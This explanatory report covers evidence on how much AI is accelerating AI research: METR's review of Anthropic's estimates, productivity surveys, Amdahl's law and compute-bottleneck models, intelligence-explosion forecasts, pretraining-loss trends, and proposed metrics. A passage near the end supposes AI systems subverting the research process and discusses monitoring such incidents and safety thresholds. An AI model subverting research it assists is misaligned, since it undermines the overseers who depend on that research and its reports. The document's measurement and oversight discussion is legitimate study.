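By August 2026 Anthropic was estimating AI's effect on its research as a whole, and its public Risk Report stated that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low, but concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

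### Faster work and more valuable work

One problem with asking people about their productivity is that they can interpret the question in different ways. Suppose AI lets Ines finish her usual eight hours of work in six, and she spends the other two having an agent build a dashboard that would have taken her 16 hours by hand. She could say that AI made her three times as fast, because she did 24 hours' worth of work in eight. But if the dashboard is only as useful as one hour of her normal work, the value of her day's work has risen by an eighth.

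METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about value in three different ways, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents were thinking of speed and that this inflated their answers. It recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity rather than the engineers themselves.

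Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven of METR's respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more of the questions. METR could find public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for a common error, or overcorrected.

The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and more than a third of all respondents were academics or PhD students. The survey is better evidence of how answers differ between two ways of asking than of how much AI helps the average engineer.

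### How far the perception gap carries over

METR's 2025 trial suggests that estimates from staff surveys should be adjusted downward. Developers in the trial believed that AI had reduced the time their work took by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%, an error of 39 percentage points. If lab staff make the same error, their estimates are much too high.

It isn't clear, however, whether "the same error" would mean the same number of percentage points or the same ratio. A person who reports working twice as fast is claiming to save 50% of the time. Subtracting 39 points leaves a saving of 11%, or a speed of about 1.1 times normal. For the ratio, METR's developers thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed (1 ÷ 0.80) but were actually working at 0.84 times (1 ÷ 1.19), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

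| Reported speed | After subtracting 39 points of time saved | After dividing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

Both methods fit the trial perfectly, but they give very different answers for someone who reports a fourfold gain. We can't tell from the trial which is right, because the true effect was close to zero. Nobody has measured how far people misjudge the speedup when AI makes them much faster.

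The size of the error is also uncertain. The confidence interval on the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the gap could have been 22 to 59 points. Subtracting 59 points would turn a reported doubling of speed, which is a 50% cut in time, into a slowdown. METR knows of no other study that collected both survey answers and experimental results on the same measure from the same people.

Lab staff also differ from METR's developers in ways that could make their answers more or less accurate. They use agents every day and can see whether projects that used to take a month now take a week, which is easier to notice than a few minutes saved on a two-hour task. But they work for a company that sells the tool, and many of them helped build it. They also delegate more, so they may not remember how long the work used to take.

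The gap is still a good reason not to treat "four times" as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the real gain is zero, as people sometimes conclude when they apply the 2025 result to the labs of 2026. Comparing answers over time may be more useful than taking any one of them literally. METR's respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. If they exaggerated both by the same factor, the proportional increase is about right. But they estimated the first figure from memory a year later, and may have exaggerated it by a different factor.

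When respondents said that AI couldn't replace a junior researcher, the perception gap makes their answer more convincing, because people who overrate AI should be too quick to say that it can. The respondents may have had other reasons to say no, such as wanting the model released, but the trial gives no evidence of those.

A lab could learn much more by withholding AI from randomly chosen engineers for a few weeks. Microsoft ran a similar experiment in 2022, when Copilot was new, but had to end it early because the developers without Copilot were asking for access. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. A lab that ran such a trial now would have to persuade engineers to work without AI, and would lose some of their output during the trial.

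## From faster coding to faster AI progress

A trial that withheld AI from some of a lab's engineers would measure how much faster the others worked, but not how much sooner the lab's next model arrived. Forecasters care mainly about the AI R&D speed-up, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up AI research progress. Estimating it from faster coding takes several steps, each of which lowers or raises the estimate.

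### The work that doesn't get faster

Programmers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. The same formula applies to a research project:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

Take a project that would last 40 weeks, including 16 weeks of coding (p = 0.4). If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those 16 weeks shrink to 1.6 and the whole project takes 25.6:

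1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56

If coding became instant, the other 24 weeks would remain, and the speed-up would be 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Making coding instant rather than ten times faster saves only about another week and a half. The share of time spent coding, p, matters much more. Instant coding gives a speed-up of 1.25 if coding takes 20% of the time, and 5 if it takes 80%.

It is tempting to put o3's 44% into the formula as the share of coding time that AI removes. The project would then take 82.4% as long as before:

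1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.44) ≈ 1.21

The 44% is the share of attempts that passed, so a ten-minute fix counts as much as a two-week change. If the changes that o3 could reproduce had taken only 20% of the coding time, the speed-up would be about 1.09. Somebody has to write the prompts, find out which attempts failed and review the others. If that adds two weeks to the project, the speed-up falls from 1.21 to 1.14. The calculation also assumes that the test's pull requests are typical of the lab's coding, which is doubtful.

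Amdahl's law assumes that the steps of research never overlap. If a researcher writes code while waiting for an experiment, and the experiment takes longer than the coding, then faster coding may not produce the result any sooner. The law also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which can make it too pessimistic. When code takes less time to write, a team might test five versions of an idea instead of one, or build a tool that shortens the analysis.

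The share of the work that only people can do may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this in an economic model of AI research. More efficient AI does more of the work it can already do on the same chips, which raises s in Amdahl's law, while more capable AI takes over tasks that used to require people, which raises p. If the human-only share fell from 60% to 30%, the highest possible speed-up would double, from 1.67 to 3.33. A model that learned to choose good experiments could therefore speed up research more than one that wrote the same code in half the time.

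### Chips as a second input

Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a lab can't always make up for a shortage of chips by adding people or agents. Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

output = (½Cᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/ᵖ), where the exponent ᵖ = (σ − 1)/σ

C is the computing power for experiments, and L is research labor from people or AI. Both start at 1. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is close to zero, extra labor is useless without extra computing power. If σ is high, better planning and smaller experiments can make up for most of a shortage of computing power.

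Suppose labor rises tenfold and the supply of chips stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

times as high as before. This is Amdahl's law again, with p at one half. At an elasticity of 1, the function turns into √(C × L), and output rises √10 ≈ 3.2 times.

| Elasticity | 4 times the labor | 10 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
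| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 4.6 | No limit |

Labor alone hits a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1. The elasticity therefore matters for the debate about a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving AI without additional chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily AI labs can substitute between computing power and researchers, based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and the labs used more of it per employee. This approach gives an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of computing, labs used about 2.6% more computing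 power per employee.

But the models also grew, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that counted experiments near the size of each lab's largest models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation on a chip became cheaper. This version estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labor can't replace large experiments at all.

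The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each lab in each year. To estimate how much computing power went to research, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab and year. They call this the coarsest of their variables. They also pieced together many of the wages from job postings and similar sources.

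The disagreement is over whether small experiments can replace large ones. Labs have always extrapolated from small models, and Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't remove the bottleneck if AI extrapolates no better than people do. AI would have to become better than people at extrapolating or at choosing which experiments to run. Some models in TasteVal matched experts while using less computing time, which suggests that AI may be able to choose experiments better, but each of those tasks used a single chip.

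### Did a doubling of speed disprove the bottleneck?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, expects weaker bottlenecks than many economists do. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) splits the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before convinced Davidson that better models were supplying much more labor than expected.

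Chips matter for how much that labor increases total effort, and Davidson made only a minor update on this question. A doubling that came from extra labor would rule out the strongest bottleneck views, but chips could still become a limit somewhat later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Some of the best methods may also work only in very large models, and a lab that couldn't keep increasing the size of its training runs would never discover them.

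The production function supports this caution. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, output can't quite double even with unlimited labor, so an observed doubling would be strong evidence against those values. But the equal weights are only an assumption. If labor has a weight of 0.7 and the elasticity is unchanged, 3.5 times as much labor is enough to double output, and the maximum speed-up is 3.3 times. A lab in that position would seem free of bottlenecks after its first doubling, even though a second would be impossible.

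The doubling is also uncertain. METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, would fit almost any elasticity in the table except those close to zero.

If a lab with a fixed number of chips runs ten times as many agents, it has fewer chips left for experiments, so multiplying L by ten while C stays the same assumes that the extra labor comes from better models or extra hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power that runs AI researchers from the power that runs their experiments, and adds training compute and data as further possible bottlenecks.

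Even with plenty of chips, good ideas may become harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When AI does all the research, more efficient software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, the added researchers outweigh the rising difficulty and progress accelerates. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but warns that they rely on limited data and simplified models. It calls the evidence on chips mixed. The limited data available suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

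### How forecasters use the speed-up

Assumptions about bottlenecks are central to the work of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a speed-up of 1.5 means that a fictional lab makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. By March 2027 the lab runs the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Its speed-up is only fourfold, because coding labor has diminishing returns and other parts of research slow progress. This is a severe bottleneck, since at an elasticity of 1 with equal weights, a sixteenfold increase in labor would be enough for a fourfold speed-up.

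Small speed-ups matter to these forecasts because they bring forward the models that produce larger ones. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mostly because it assumed less help from AI in the years before that point. Events since then have looked more like the original scenario. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges METR's twofold estimate for Anthropic to be several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

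Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that each improvement in AI shortens the wait for the next. If speed instead doubled only once, a model planned for two years away would arrive in one, and work on the next model would continue at the doubled speed without accelerating further.

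Critics of *AI 2027* have objected to how much depends on assumptions like this. In many runs of the scenario's original timelines model, each doubling of AI's time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, then all the later ones, however many there are, fit within

5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The physicist who blogs as titotal pointed out in 2025 that such a curve reaches any given level of ability by a fixed date, almost regardless of how capable models are at the start. The acceleration may still be real, but the objection means that a forecaster needs evidence for the compounding itself, and a single measurement of twice the old speed provides very little.

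### Capability scores sped up before agents could help much

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one of the few long records of AI progress. It follows the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives every model an ability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, then adjusts both until they fit the known results. This puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

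The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, from October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight possible curves to older results on four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted newer results. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the trend for other models.

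The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that labs had not trained models for this kind of setting, though the index had only about a year of earlier data for detecting a change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

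Automated engineering can't explain much of this acceleration, because in late 2024 o1 was passing only about one in eight of OpenAI's replayed pull requests. A more likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives rewards for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3. The two models were about equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Better coding was one result of this improvement in training, and pull-request scores rose to 44% over the same period.

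### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The first stage of training, pretraining, teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, or token. Lower pretraining loss means better predictions. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a test set, then average the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of about 0.69.

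In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, loss falls more in nine months of the new trend (0.12) than in three years of the old one (0.07). The usual scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power.

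The break is striking partly because the models had improved so little before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at this than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Large gains began with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz also reports some doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out code to test on. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

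Broader capability scores show no break in early 2026 to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss, so that acceleration doesn't mean AI was improving seven times as fast. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens when they answer, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a better pretrained model might have a smaller advantage once every model can reason at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

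### What "algorithmic progress" includes

Anthropic replied to OpenAI with its own loss curve. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have usually been too high. If so, bigger training runs can't account for most of Anthropic's gains. Chips are still important because the lab needs them for the experiments that lead to better methods, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

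Algorithmic progress is also a broad category, covering anything that gets more ability out of the same amount of training computation, including cleaner data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Over those years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain, or a little under twofold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated about sixfold a year with a very different method.

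Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too. They also think the main benefit of new designs was making huge training runs possible, which efficiency comparisons between small models don't measure.

Still, if much of the progress comes from data, automation could speed it up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has noted that many past improvements in data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different datasets and comparing the results. This is ordinary research engineering with a clear score, and models already do this sort of work well.

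### Is AI the cause?

A lab might speed up because it has more chips or staff, its people had a good idea, it adopted a competitor's method late, or AI was doing part of the research. METR spent 11 weeks trying to separate these causes at Anthropic. It reviewed training compute, staffing data and internal test results, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025 than a year later.

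If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, as METR tentatively estimated, it would have produced a speed-up of about 1.8. That is more than Amdahl's law allows when coding takes 40% of research time, even if coding were instant. Engineering may take up more of the work at Anthropic, or the models may also be speeding up other tasks, such as analyzing results. They may also be making it worthwhile to run experiments that researchers would have skipped before.

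The 80% is a judgment, and METR had no decisive evidence for it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't involve coding agents. The overall ECI record accelerated in 2024 because OpenAI's progress did, and its models then took the lead. Anthropic's own scores did not speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. If each lab had a single doubling of about the same size, reasoning training could explain both, with Anthropic getting its full benefit about a year after OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents for the earlier doubling, because the agents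 weren't good enough yet.

How much of the faster progress can be attributed to AI assistance also depends on the choice of trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they fit a one-time jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's assessment argues against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump combined with a steeper slope would leave less to attribute to AI assistance.

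Reasoning training can't explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, because pretraining comes before it. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) proposes a more mundane explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its staff kept finding improvements that it couldn't yet use in a large model. Once it had solved the scaling problems, it could apply all those improvements and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened but treats it as the default explanation until a better one appears, and the timing fits it well.

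These explanations lead to different predictions. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning training, its progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, its loss should soon fall more slowly. If AI assistance is the main cause, progress should keep accelerating as the assistants improve, unless chips become a bottleneck. One year of data from each lab isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, especially when a new model arrives only every month or two.

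More data from OpenAI would help sooner. Raschka would like to see its loss figures plotted against training compute. If the 2026 models fall on the same curve as the older ones, larger training runs explain the drop in loss. If they fall well below it, OpenAI has become better at pretraining, though people could still have made the improvements.

To separate the contribution of human ideas from that of automated engineering, a lab would need records of the work. It could list the changes that most improved a new model's efficiency and ask, for each one, who proposed it, who wrote the code, and how long it would have waited for an engineer without AI. If a researcher had an idea in 2024 and an agent built it in 2026, the improvement needed both, and giving 80% of the credit to either would be arbitrary. The waiting time is more informative because it measures how much later the improvement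 would have come without AI.

Anthropic has a practical reason to settle the question because its July 2026 safety policy includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. The threshold is met if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to chips or other inputs. Before its stock-market listing, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. "Plausibly" is a low standard of proof, which seems right for a warning sign, since a lab that waited for conclusive evidence could learn of the acceleration too late to act on it.

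### Proposals for better measurements

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that capability benchmarks may not reflect how far labs have automated their research or what the consequences are. They want companies and independent organizations, with government support, to track several other measures, including how researchers divide their time. This data would replace the assumed 40% in the Amdahl's law example with a measured figure, and changes in it would show whether researchers were moving from coding to other work or just reviewing code instead. The records would be more useful if they included time spent waiting for chips.

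Another proposed metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. If labs published this share every year, along with what they paid for each, economists could repeat Whitfill and Wu's analysis without applying one lab's 2024 ratio to every lab. A rising capital share wouldn't prove by itself that AI was replacing researchers, because a lab can also buy chips to train larger models.

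Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. They propose counting incidents in which AI subverts the research process, though a low count could reflect poor monitoring rather than few incidents.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss as a shared measure for slowing down. Labs would agree on loss limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Loss is harder to saturate than a benchmark like Monorepo-Bench, and using it doesn't require judging what an engineer's time is worth. But companies can't easily compare losses when they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, and pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning.

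According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could spend the pause finding better ways to train. A limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as about equally advanced, although o3 scored 22 points higher on capability and could do far more of OpenAI's engineering.
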